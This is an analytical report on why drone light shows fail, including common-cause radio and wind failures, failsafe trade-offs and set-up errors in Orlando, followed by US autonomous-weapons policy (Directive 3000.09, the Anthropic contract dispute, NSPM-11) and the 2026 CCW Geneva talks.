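If each of 1,000 drones had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a show, independently of the others, there would be an average of one failure every ten shows. Two or more drones would fail in about one show in 200, and three or more in about one in 6,500. The chance of 89 drones failing in the same show would be less than 1 in 10^200.

The real failure rate may be much higher, but even if each drone had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the average show would lose ten, and losing 89 would still be practically impossible. Losing 89 would be normal only if about one drone in 11 failed at every show, and no company could stay in business with that failure rate.

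The drones' failures were therefore connected. The radio problem may have affected many drones directly, in a common-cause failure, or there may have been a chain reaction in which falling drones knocked down others. The harbour worker described a "cascading failure" that began on the southern side of the bay. Skymagic's account points to a common cause, but some of the 89 may have fallen because other drones hit them.

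In March 2025, by contrast, only one drone in a swarm of 540 climbed out of formation over Durham, England. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted its height estimate, so its software made it climb to correct a descent that wasn't happening. The accident report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) describes no such problem with the other 539.

### Why spare motors and spare drones don't help

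In an article in Aerospace Testing International, Queensland roboticists Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts list several protections against single failures, including extra motors and backup flight computers. An extra motor can save a drone when another motor wears out, but it can't help a drone that lacks accurate position data.

Suppose the 0.1 failures per show are all motor failures, and that in one show in 1,000 a radio disturbance also brings down 90 drones. The disturbance adds an average of 0.09 losses per show, for a total of 0.19. Perfect spare motors would remove the 0.1 and leave the 0.09. The company would see far fewer drones fall on ordinary nights and might conclude that its shows were now very safe, but a radio disturbance would still bring down 90 drones in one show in 1,000.

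Spare drones can replace a drone that fails its checks on the ground, but they use the same software and radio as the others. A disturbance that brings down the other drones can therefore also bring down any spares already in the air.

A backup works better if it does not rely on the same signals as the main system. For example, cameras that track landmarks could supply a position when the radio corrections fail, although a dark harbour may not offer many landmarks. A large enough and well-placed empty area around the show protects people regardless of why the drones fall.

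### How wind brought down the Melbourne show

In Melbourne, wind caused 427 of the 500 drones to end up in the harbour. The manufacturer's wind limit was 15.6 knots (8 metres a second). In the 40 minutes before launch, wind readings at ground level were between 12 and 14 knots, and the copilot thought conditions were suitable. The pilot pointed out that nobody had measured the gusts at the height of the show, but launched without taking more readings. Higher up, the drones met winds of more than twice the limit.

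The ATSB ruled out spoofing (false satellite signals) because the positions on the ground computer matched security camera footage. The same computer displayed the wind speed affecting the drones, but the pilot didn't know about this function, and the software had no alarm for excessive wind.

Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, 45 drones were reporting errors. Another 78 were out of position within the next half-minute, but the script moved the swarm towards the show area. The pilot tried to make the drones hold their positions, but hadn't selected any drones to receive the command. A second attempt five seconds later reached every drone still connected. By then, about a minute had passed since the first errors, and the wind was too strong for many drones to stay in place. Less than a minute later, the computer lost contact with almost 400 drones in 20 seconds.

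The pilot was also under pressure. Company managers had come to watch, the client wanted to know whether the show would go ahead, and the crew had changed the show's position less than 15 minutes before launch to clear a boat's mast. The company has since added test flights to measure the wind, and the crew must now decide at several points during the launch whether to continue.

### What a drone does when it loses its signal

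A drone that loses contact with its operator or can't reliably determine its position needs an automatic response, known as a failsafe. Designers usually choose among four failsafes, each of which can be sensible for a single drone but dangerous in a group of hundreds.

| Response | Why it can suit a lone drone | What can go wrong in a dense group |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | It gives the pilot time to think | Drones drift into each other, or one that missed the command flies through the rest |
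| Return to launch | It brings the drone back to a clear area | Hundreds of drones cross paths on their way to the same place |
| Land where it is | It gets the drone down under control | Higher drones descend onto lower ones, and all of them land on whatever is below |
| Cut power | It stops a runaway drone from going further | Drones fall onto each other or onto the crowd |

Hovering works only if the drone can still measure and hold its position. When drones are 1.5 metres apart, a position error of several metres can send two of them to the same spot. Sydney's stop command apparently worked because most of the fleet still had accurate positions. Drones can also hover only for a limited time. A Melbourne drone's battery lasted for at most about 26 minutes of hovering.

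The ATSB says that ordering the whole Melbourne swarm to return would probably have caused many collisions, so pilots preferred to use that command for single drones or small groups. Yet Skymagic seems to have brought back more than 900 drones. It doesn't explain how in its statement, but returning them in stages or along separate paths would reduce the risk of collisions.

Landing in place was a fairly good choice over Cockle Bay, where most of the drones fell into water, but over a packed square it would have brought 89 drones down among the spectators.

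Cutting power is usually the last resort. The Melbourne drones were supposed to turn back if they crossed the geofence, a virtual boundary around the flight area, and to shut off their motors if they failed to return. In Durham, the runaway drone's motors cut at 196 metres, and it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the sterile area, which extended 60 metres past the show on every side. Drones that fly higher need more empty ground around them because they can travel further sideways as they fall. A fall from 196 metres takes at least 6.3 seconds, long enough for a drone moving sideways at 10 metres a second to travel about 60 metres.

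These responses can also interfere with one another. At one point in Melbourne, some drones were holding position, some were heading back and some were landing, while seven were still trying to perform the show. Each drone was following a reasonable rule, but the combination made collisions more likely.

### The set-up errors in Orlando

The Orlando accident began with mistakes by people on the ground. On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements launched 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, for a holiday show at Lake Eola. Drones collided soon after take-off, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery.

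WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) summarises the investigators' final report. The pilot had set the show's centre about 5 metres from the correct point, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and some of those paths crossed. The show was also rotated by about 7 degrees, which moves a point 100 metres from the pivot by about 12 metres (2 × 100 × sin 3.5°). The misalignment brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.

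The set-up errors made the drones collide and also reduced the distance meant to protect people from a collision. The flight paths and the safety distance depended on the same settings, so they were not separate safeguards, though a company might count them as such.

The geofence was also set incorrectly. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot hadn't updated the laptop, so a stray drone could get closer to the audience before crossing the boundary.

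### The warnings before take-off

The first warning was that about five drones weren't accepting the launch data. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the crew got all 500 onto the network about five minutes before the show and restarted the whole fleet. Two drones still had problems, so the crew removed them, and everything else showed green.

Those green indicators were misleading because a drone can work properly with the wrong instructions, and nobody had sent the file containing the final flight paths. The software could have caught this by comparing the file on every drone with the approved version and blocking the launch if any differed. It would also have needed to check the show's position separately, since comparing files would not reveal a wrong position shared by all 500 drones.

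The last warning came at lift-off, when the drones failed to rise in even layers. They were still near the launch site, so this was probably the best moment to stop the show. Requiring the drones to pause there until each one reports the right position could have prevented both the Orlando and Melbourne accidents.

### Why the show went on

After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones and let them finish the show. He judged this safer than pausing it and recovering drones in mid-air, given the steps involved and the paths the drones would have to take. They landed without further trouble.

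His decision probably made no difference to the injured boy. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the drone that hit the boy flew for less than a minute. It climbed to about 138 feet (42 metres), hovered briefly and then descended, reaching 66 miles an hour. Even without air resistance, a fall from that height would reach only 64 miles an hour, so the motors were probably still driving it. The drone crossed the geofence and was travelling at about 45 miles an hour when it hit him.

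The decision to let the other drones continue is harder to judge. Judging by the ATSB's warning, a mass return could have caused more collisions, but continuing kept hundreds of drones flying 18 metres closer to the crowd than planned, which the pilot presumably didn't know. Nothing else fell on anyone, but that doesn't show that continuing was the safer choice.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre correctly, and the FAA lists a licence suspension for safety violations at the show. But Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the critical settings. The pilot had flown about 300 shows in three years, and a company that runs so many should expect even a careful person to enter a wrong number eventually. He told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have prevented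 the accident.

Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, larger safety zones and independent checks of the settings, and has locked some flight settings. The independent checks are probably more important than the extra pilot, because the Melbourne show already had a copilot, who favoured launching. A second person helps most by measuring something separately, such as the positions of the corner drones, instead of reading the same laptop.

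### Swarms that coordinate among themselves

Light-show drones follow separate scripts and don't adjust to one another. Drones in a coordinating swarm exchange information and change course in response, so if one drifted in the wind, its neighbours could move out of the way. Such a swarm might avoid many of the collisions seen in these shows.

An autonomous swarm would have much less protection against a common cause of failure, because its drones would still share software, weather and probably radio frequencies. Losing the radio could do more harm to the swarm than to a light show, because the swarm's drones would need it to coordinate, whereas a show drone carries its whole script on board and can keep flying without a link.

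Coordination also lets errors spread between drones. If one drone reported its position 5 metres too far east, its neighbours might swerve to avoid a drone that wasn't there, and other drones might then swerve to avoid them. Tests on single drones would not reveal this kind of emergent behaviour, which the ICRC warns about.

A failsafe is harder to choose for an attack swarm than for a light show, whose organisers can fly over a harbour and keep people away from the water's edge. Returning to the launch site could bring armed drones back over the operator's own troops, and landing or cutting power could leave explosives in a street. Hovering only delays the choice until the batteries run low.

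## The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, sets out a procedure for catching such problems before a weapon enters service. It covers weapons that select their own targets and weapons that home in on targets a person has picked. One of its stated purposes is to make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful.

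In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by 5 December no new text was public. People outside the government therefore don't know whether the update is finished or what it changes, and can judge only the 2023 version.

### Judgment, testing and limits

The directive's central requirement is that designers let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that this means deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not controlling it by hand. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation.

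Some flexibility makes sense, since a crew facing a barrage of missiles can't deliberate over each one, but it also makes the requirement hard to violate. Whoever sent the ten quadcopters to Bakhmut exercised human judgment over the use of force by choosing the area, the time and the number of drones. The directive has no test for whether that was enough.

The testing rules require a weapon to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for emergent behaviour. After the main operational tests, any further change requires new tests to check that the safety features still work. This kind of retesting is supposed to catch faults like the one that made Amazon's drones fall in Oregon.

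The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds, without specifying how many tests are enough or how many mistakes are too many. The Department of Defense also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. This is honest, because any weapon that can attack could attack the wrong thing. But two officials could disagree about whether the same test results are acceptable.

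A weapon must also finish its attacks within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A drone with a jammed link can't get input, so it would have to stop.

Limiting the search area can make a drone's choices much more accurate. The hypothetical recogniser described earlier flagged about 5 real targets and 20 other objects among 1,000, so only 19% of its choices were right. If scouts could narrow the search to a place with the same 5 targets and just 100 other objects, it would flag only 2 of the others, and about 70% of its choices would be right. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a drone to search a whole town for two hours has complied with this rule.

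### Two reviews by senior officials

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

At the first review, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that realistic tests are planned, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second, they check that tests have shown engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour, and that somebody is monitoring for changes in its surroundings or use that could make it fail.

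A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings can trigger both reviews again. This is sensible, because a software update can turn a drone with last-mile autonomy into a self-targeting one. But somebody has to decide which changes are substantial. Recognition software in Ukraine needs constant retraining as the enemy finds new camouflage. Requiring two reviews for every retraining would keep the software permanently out of date, but without any reviews the weapon in use might soon have little in common with the one officials approved.

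### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior reviews, though they still need testing and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people on board, against fast or massed attacks by objects such as missiles
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles against objects
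- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

A new weapon like the Patriot would probably fall under the second exemption when defending a base in automatic mode. An approaching aircraft presumably counts as an object even with a crew on board. The directive requires that supervisors be able to stop such a weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is a better standard than only requiring an off switch. But the exemption still covers the type of weapon with the best-documented friendly-fire deaths.

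The first exemption may be even wider, because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. In Zaporizhzhia, the Russian operators chose a petrol station and the software apparently chose what to hit there. An American official could argue that the tanks and pumps at one station are a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. Another could reply that the operators selected only the location and not the objects there, and the directive doesn't settle which reading is correct.

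The armed services initially decide which weapons to submit for review. A working group of officials can advise them, but only if they ask. The department must document each decision that a weapon is exempt, which at least gives auditors a record.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate testing requirements. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping these waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous. An army at war sometimes needs a weapon immediately, so a ban on waivers would be unrealistic. But testers also have less time to find faults when a weapon is needed urgently, so the weapons that skip review may need it most.

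### The directive doesn't require a human in the loop

The Pentagon's directive defines weapons that can attack without further human intervention and describes how to get them approved. The phrase "in the loop" doesn't appear in it. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision and co-wrote the paper on the automation-bias experiments described earlier, told Breaking Defense at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Many people, including some in the Pentagon, still believe it requires a human in the loop. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

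The official's statement is also historically wrong, because in 2003 the Patriot's automatic mode could fire unless a person stopped it. The military may now keep a person in the loop for every strike, but commanders could change that practice without rewriting the directive. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed weapons that work with a human out of the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service.

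### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026, the AI company Anthropic sought a stricter rule through its contract. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against both uses.

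Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems. Anthropic sued, according to AP.

If the directive had required a human in the loop, Anthropic's condition on weapons would have placed few new limits on the Pentagon. The Pentagon could still have objected on principle, because voters can't remove a software supplier as they can a government, and a commander can't rely on a product that its maker may withdraw. In favor of the condition, the maker of an AI model may know better than its customer where the model is unreliable. Requiring only that a use be lawful also sets a low bar for safety, since the laws of war allow for some reasonable mistakes.

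Trump's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), sided with the Pentagon. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. The ban on unapproved changes has a safety benefit, because a supplier's update can break a working system. The ban on disabling is riskier. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it had safety concerns. A maker that discovered a dangerous fault would have to persuade the military to stop using the weapon.

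### The targeting doctrine and the order to rewrite

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new guidance on how its forces choose targets, but didn't announce it. The guidance isn't classified, but the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would move from initiating actions ("in the loop") to monitoring them ("on the loop"). The chapter also says that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

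The doctrine describes a possible future and doesn't order anyone to field such weapons. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

Requiring human approval may not be enough either. Weeks before approving the new guidance, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children, according to Bloomberg. NOTUS reports that the school was mistakenly labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It is unclear whether AI helped choose the target. By the Pentagon's account, a person makes every such decision, so human approval did not prevent the strike. A person who checks a target against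 outdated data is in much the same position as Amazon's pilots were with the crane.

The June memorandum describes the new directive only roughly. The directive must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and the department must review it every year. CSIS links the annual review to how quickly AI is changing. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology would be outdated six months later.

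The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires testing and says that AI systems must be "controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A self-targeting drone with no radio link arguably doesn't meet that definition once launched. The new directive could resolve this by treating the limits set before launch as a form of control, which would permit the drones that work best under jamming, or by requiring a link, which would rule them out.

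### Friendly fire and the loss of bases

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, asked Hegseth how the updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. Gallego (2026) also asked about the danger that an enemy could trick an American weapon into killing allied soldiers or local civilians so that the host country would restrict or close American bases.

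The enemy could gain far more from misleading a drone than from shooting it down. Suppose a decoy or a false satellite signal causes an American drone based in an allied country to attack a bus there. The attack might kill 20 people, and the ally's parliament might then ban all American flights. Latvia's government fell after two stray drones hit empty oil tanks, so a government would probably come under great pressure if a drone hit a bus. A test that measured only whether the drone found its targets would miss this danger.

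Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter. Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders do want to avoid friendly fire, but the Patriot's identification equipment had failed in many exercises before 2003, and the Army had not fixed it.

### What Congress has proposed

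According to NOTUS, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, so that a defence secretary couldn't drop them. It would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its safety testing with Congress. It would also forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

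The last of these repeats the directive's vaguest phrase without defining it. The incident reports would probably help more, because they would show which failures keep happening, however people interpret "appropriate."

### A command for autonomous warfare

While the directive was being rewritten, Hegseth set out to buy and field these weapons faster. On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command partly operational by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

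Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes congressional support for the command as shaky. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create a command under existing law, but the commander would need Senate confirmation and the special budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate committee's own bill would authorise a similar robotics command and let it run operational tests. A command that buys, uses and tests the same weapons would have a reason to pass them.

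The two officials planning the new command wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This is better than relying on manufacturers' claims. But combat performance usually means successful strikes, and the Ukrainian hit rates show that such figures can omit whatever else a drone hit. The directive also treats combat as operational use, so an autonomous weapon would need its second approval, an exemption or a waiver before it could be judged on its combat performance.

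### Whether faster approval saves lives

Supporters of faster deployment argue that delay also kills people. In September, Hegseth told commanders considering defences against drones to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should now review counter-drone weapons within 10 days of getting the information they need, and that officials should issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Russia, meanwhile, has been learning from self-targeting drones in combat since 2025, and an American army without comparable drones might have to send soldiers where Russia can send machines.

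The opposing argument is that a new weapon's worst faults are often ones nobody has found yet, so it takes time to become confident in it. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining what to hit, but said people must be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP.

Both arguments can be right about different weapons. Suppose an interceptor would save one soldier a week, and a review takes six months. About 26 soldiers it could have saved would die during the review. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the review would catch a fault that would otherwise kill 100 people, skipping it would lead to 10 deaths on average, so the army should skip it. If the same review were for an attack drone that would save only one soldier a month, the delay would lead to six deaths,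 so the army should do the review. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, but an interceptor over an empty stretch of front is clearly a better candidate for quick approval than a drone that hunts vehicles in a town.

Interim approval could be a good compromise if it also limits how many drones the army launches. After 300 test flights without a wrong attack, the army could be 95% confident only that the rate of wrong attacks is below about one in 100. If it then launched 5,000 drones, it might still make nearly 50 wrong attacks. If it first launched 50 in a place with few civilians and inspected what they hit, it would get most of its evidence before launching the rest, which carry most of the risk.

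It is also unclear how much the directive slows development. When the 2023 version came out, advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that its flowchart and working group would help developers by clarifying the route to approval without adding major new limits. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders don't know how long reviews take or how often reviewers find a serious fault, so they can't tell whether the reviews cause significant delays or are just a formality.

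### What an outsider can check

The 2023 directive is public, but the Pentagon doesn't publish individual reviews. Congress gets more information under laws that the Congressional Research Service lists.

| Information | What the Pentagon must tell Congress |
|---|---|
| Changes to the directive | What changed and why, within 30 days |
| Autonomous weapons approved and deployed | A report every year through 2029 |
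| Waivers | A notification of each one |

Under the rule on changes, the defence committees should learn of a new directive even if the public doesn't. The rule on waivers is especially useful, because a sudden rise in the number of waivers would show that they were becoming routine. But members of Congress still depend on the department to describe its own weapons accurately.

In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that three of the 10 officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned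 with the department's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the principles come from a non-binding memo. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because the directive requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon enters service. The answers also show that auditors can ask useful questions without revealing how any particular weapon works.

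The Pentagon could publish similar information itself, such as the yearly number of reviews, refusals and waivers, the typical length of a review, and the number of unintended engagements. None of these figures would help an enemy defeat a particular drone. The number of unintended engagements would mean little unless the Pentagon also said how often anyone checked what its drones had hit.

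## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive binds only American forces, and the American government can rewrite it alone. For more than a decade, governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether all armies should follow the same rules for weapons that select their own targets. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. The treaty has separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and supporters of binding rules want a new one for autonomous weapons.

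### Why one country can block a text

The convention has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can stop a text by objecting. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a draft, the chance of all 128 accepting it would be about 28% (0.99^128). In practice, governments often keep quiet about wording they dislike, but the drafters still have to remove anything that even one party refuses to accept.

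Singapore gave a good reason for putting up with the consensus rule. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. That has happened with landmines. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines left the consensus process and signed their own treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left. Consensus can also produce a ban, as it did in 1995, when the CCW's parties banned blinding lasers before armies had put them into general use.

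### What the experts agreed in September

A group of government experts spent 30 formal meeting days over three years on "a set of elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

The group had struggled for years to define an autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft from December, described a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Before the group adopted its final version, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for, according to a United Nations transcript. By his reading, a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out an attack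 have chosen the specific target, or a "specific group of targets" such as a particular formation. The weapon is autonomous if they have only named a type of target and left the software to find examples.

This is clearer than the Pentagon's similar phrase, "specific target group". By the chair's reading, the drone in Zaporizhzhia would probably count as autonomous, because its software apparently searched for types of object. The reading also means that the same drone can count as autonomous in one attack but not in another, depending on whether its software or a person picks the target, which will make a rule harder to enforce.

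The September text affirms that the laws of war apply to these weapons, that people must exercise "control and human judgment", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Accident investigators would probably miss traceability most, since it would let them reconstruct what a system did. Brazil and the ICRC complained that the text also no longer explicitly banned weapons whose effects users can't anticipate.

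The delegates argued about word order. Earlier drafts had "human judgment and control", which Israel thought might imply that a person must control the weapon continuously. The group swapped "judgment" and "control". In a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Pakistan's delegate worried that "control" without "human" before it could describe something a machine does to itself.

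### The November review conference

The parties hold a review conference every five years, and supporters of a treaty hoped negotiations would start at the one on 16–20 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed this, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty.

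Russia slowed the conference with procedural objections, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings had to be cancelled. In September, Russia had complained that campaign groups used their speaking time to accuse governments, and argued that the rules gave these groups no automatic right to speak.

Delegates reached a deal on 21 November. Some had refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. But the convention will presumably still work by consensus in 2028, so the governments that blocked binding rules this year could block them again.

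The alternative is the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. Anews reports that in October, 163 states backed a resolution in one of its committees calling for an instrument on autonomous weapons. Support was broad, but those governments haven't necessarily agreed to any particular ban, and a treaty negotiated there could end up like the one on landmines.

### What each limit would prevent

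The ICRC's proposal is the most detailed. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restrict the rest. The table compares the main limits under discussion with the kinds of failure described in earlier sections.

| Limit | Failure it could prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No unpredictable weapons | Strange behaviour in new surroundings or large swarms | States may disagree about how predictable is enough |
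| No targeting of people | Attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers | People inside or beside a targeted vehicle may die |
| Only objects that are military by nature | Attacks on something that is no longer a lawful target | Software may mistake a tractor for a tank |
| A limited area | A search that spreads into a town | A drone with a false position may leave the area |
| A limited time | Attacks after the situation has changed | Civilians may arrive within minutes |
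| A limited number of attacks | One fault causing repeated wrong attacks | Many single-use drones may share the fault |
| A supervisor who can stop the attack | Mistakes that a person notices in time | Jamming may cut the link |

The proposed ban on targeting people is the most ambitious. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC says it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which weapons that target people wouldn't risk serious violations. It also worries that police forces and criminals would acquire them. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. If the story of the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut is true, the ban would come after such weapons had already been used.

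"Military by nature" includes tanks, missiles and warships. The ICRC contrasts them with a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and, say, schoolchildren in the afternoon. An autonomous weapon launched against the bus might arrive after it had returned to civilian use, whereas a tank would still be military. This limit would have ruled out the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target, even if army lorries sometimes filled up there.

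Limits on area and time work best together because a timer can still end the search if spoofing takes a drone out of its permitted area. Norway wanted weapons to need new permission after a set number of attacks, but 100 identical drones that each attack once could all comply and still hit 100 wrong targets on the same foggy day. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover all the drones launched together.

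These rules would have done little about the Ukrainian drones that crashed in Finland and the Baltic states. Most apparently followed set routes to targets that people had chosen, so they would fall outside the definition.

### The case for binding rules

Existing law requires commanders to spare civilians and take precautions, but doesn't specify how long a self-targeting drone may search or what it may search for. Two armies could therefore follow the same law and fly very different missions. Austria warned in September that many national interpretations would weaken the law, and said another round of discussion wouldn't settle the open questions. A clear limit would also let a junior officer refuse an order to send such a drone to attack petrol stations without having to win an argument about proportionality.

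Supporters also want to act before armies come to depend on these weapons. The ICRC (2026) argues that the risks will be much harder to contain once the weapons are in wide use. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year negotiation, arguing that states had already identified what a treaty needs. At the September meeting, the ICRC's delegate stressed that the experts had finished their job.

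The argument about timing is persuasive, but weaker than it was a few years ago. Russia already uses self-targeting drones in combat, so negotiators would now have to persuade at least one army to give up weapons it has.

### Why Russia, the United States and Israel object

The three governments are often grouped together because they all opposed a binding mandate in November, but they gave rather different reasons in their September statements.

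Russia rejected new restrictions outright. Its delegate said that existing law fully covers these weapons, that there was no convincing argument for further limits, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. That is possible, but Russia's use of such drones against petrol stations weakens its case for letting each state set its own limits.

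The United States argued that the experts needed more time. It praised the definition and the wording on human judgment, but said the group hadn't worked out in detail how existing law applies, or when a modified weapon needs a new review. It suggested several years of work, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about each state's practice. The point about modifications is strong, because recognition software may need retraining every few weeks. Norway answered that negotiators could settle such questions as they went along, with technical experts meeting alongside them, as the CCW's parties had done for unexploded munitions.

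Israel made the most precise objections. It said the law requires a lawful result but doesn't prescribe how people must reach it. In its view, people can exercise judgment when they design a weapon, plan a mission or set its limits, without watching the whole flight. Israel therefore wanted the text to present limits on area or time as useful tools, not duties. It also opposed requiring a person to approve every change a system makes to its mission, because some changes may stay within limits people have already set.

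Singapore added the example of an air-defence system, which may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. This is a decisive objection to constant human control, which neither the ICRC nor Norway was asking for. The ICRC said that people must control a weapon's *effects*, which they can partly do by choosing where and when to use it.

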